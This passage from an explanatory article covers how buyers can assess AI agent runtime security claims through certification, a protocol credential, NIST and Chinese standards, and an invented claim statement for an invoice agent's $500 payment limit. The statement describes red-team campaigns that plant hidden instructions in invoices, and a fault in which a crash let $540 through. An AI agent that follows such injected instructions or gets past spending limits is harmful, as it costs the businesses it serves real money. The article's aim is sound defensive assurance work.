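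AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a similar case about laws that would let AI developers choose their own licensed auditors. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that insurers risk their own capital on the assessment. Such a law would concern developers of powerful AI models, and a developer's certificate wouldn't show that a particular runtime enforces a budget. But the principle also applies to AIUC, whose conflict of interest would be considerably smaller if the insurer that pays the claims also chose and paid the tester.

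On present evidence, an AIUC-1 certificate is worth more than a vendor's own announcement because someone outside the vendor attacked the product and an auditor inspected its internals. But the certificate is weak evidence about a specific limit unless the vendor also shares the scope, the failures and the latest retest results.

### A credential for engineers

A vendor might also mention that its engineers are certified. One such certification, the Agentic AI Foundation's Model Context Protocol Associate (MCPA), has a 120-minute exam. According to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Launches MCPA Certification to Validate MCP Expertise*, security and governance make up 24% of the exam, including questions on permissions and trust boundaries, and the content is tied to MCP 2026-07-28.

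The exam doesn't test software, so it can't support a claim about the runtime. The credential is more useful for choosing a tester, who needs to understand the protocol, but a multiple-choice exam doesn't test whether that person can break into a gateway.

### Standards from NIST and China

Buyers could eventually rely on government standards, which no single vendor or insurer controls. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. By early March it had produced a request for information on agent security and a concept paper on agent identity and authorization, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. Both ask for comments, and neither is a conformance test. NIST also plans voluntary guidelines.

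The initiative's topics include how to limit an agent's permissions, how to record its actions and how to revoke its access while it is working. Pillsbury, a law firm, also lists testing and assurance methods among them, so tests may follow.

China has got further with specifications. On 26 June 2026 its standards administration announced GB/Z 185-2026, a seven-document series that introduces a domestic protocol called Agent Interconnection Protocols. The documents range from identity codes to the use of external tools, according to Forkast. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* calls the series a national standard. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026), from a European project that follows Chinese standards, uses the more exact term "guiding technical documents".

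None of these accounts mentions a conformance suite, but China's agent policy of May 2026 includes plans for standards on quality evaluation, security assurance and trusted authentication, according to a translation by AppSec Adventures (2026). For now, both countries' work looks like guidance. A vendor could claim to follow the Chinese documents, but the buyer would still need to ask who tested the claim and how.

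### A claim statement for the invoice agent

A buyer can ask for a better claim without waiting for a standard. The example statement below covers the $500 limit, and its products and results are invented.

| Field | Statement |
|---|---|
| Version | Invoice runtime 4.2.1, using MCP 2026-07-28 |
| Model | Model M, release of 3 August 2026 |
| Configuration | Policy file 17, in blocking mode. Only the gateway holds a payment key, and the network blocks every other route to the payment service. A hash of all settings is attached. |
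| Boundary | Payments by the agent and all its sub-agents never exceed $500 in total, according to the payment service's ledger. |
| Attacker assumed | Someone who has studied the runtime and can put any text in an invoice, as often as they like, but doesn't control the gateway or have the company's passwords |
| Tests run | 300 forbidden payments in 30 categories, including simultaneous payments, crashes, foreign currencies and sub-agents; 400 permitted payments; two attack campaigns of five days each |
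| Failures | Version 4.2.0 allowed $540 after a crash. The vendor corrected this, and the tester repeated all the tests on 4.2.1 with new amounts and sequences. No payment then exceeded the limit. The upper limit on the failure rate is 1.0% if the 300 cases are independent, or 9.5% if cases in a category always pass or fail together. The runtime wrongly refused 6 of the 400 permitted payments (1.5%). |
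| Exclusions | Payments to the wrong account within the $500, one of which an attacker achieved; offline use; moves to another runtime; the limits on tools, depth and time, which have separate statements |
| Tester | An outside firm that the invoice company chose and paid. It sells neither runtimes nor insurance, and it published the results without needing the vendor's approval. Testing ended on 18 September 2026. |
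| Changes that void it | A new version of the runtime, gateway or policy; a new payment key or network route; a different payment service. A new model voids the campaign results but not the 300 direct tests. The whole statement lapses on 18 March 2027. |

The entry on failures includes the fault in version 4.2.0 even though the vendor corrected it. A certificate issued after the repair would normally omit the fault, but knowing about it can help a buyer see where this vendor makes mistakes and what to retest after the next release.

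The new model voids only part of the statement because the tester sent the 300 forbidden payments straight to the runtime. The attack campaigns went through the model, so their results could change if the new model follows hidden instructions more readily. If the $500 limit existed only in the prompt, a new model would void the whole statement.

Somebody also has to notice when a change voids the statement. Each time the gateway starts, it could compare the hash of its current settings with the one in the statement and alert the company if they differ. A buyer who doesn't trust the operator could use the TRACE records mentioned earlier to compare the software that ran with the software the tester examined. Microsoft says an outsider can verify these records offline. Neither check would detect a second payment key on another machine, so the company would still need to compare the payment ledger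 with the gateway's log.
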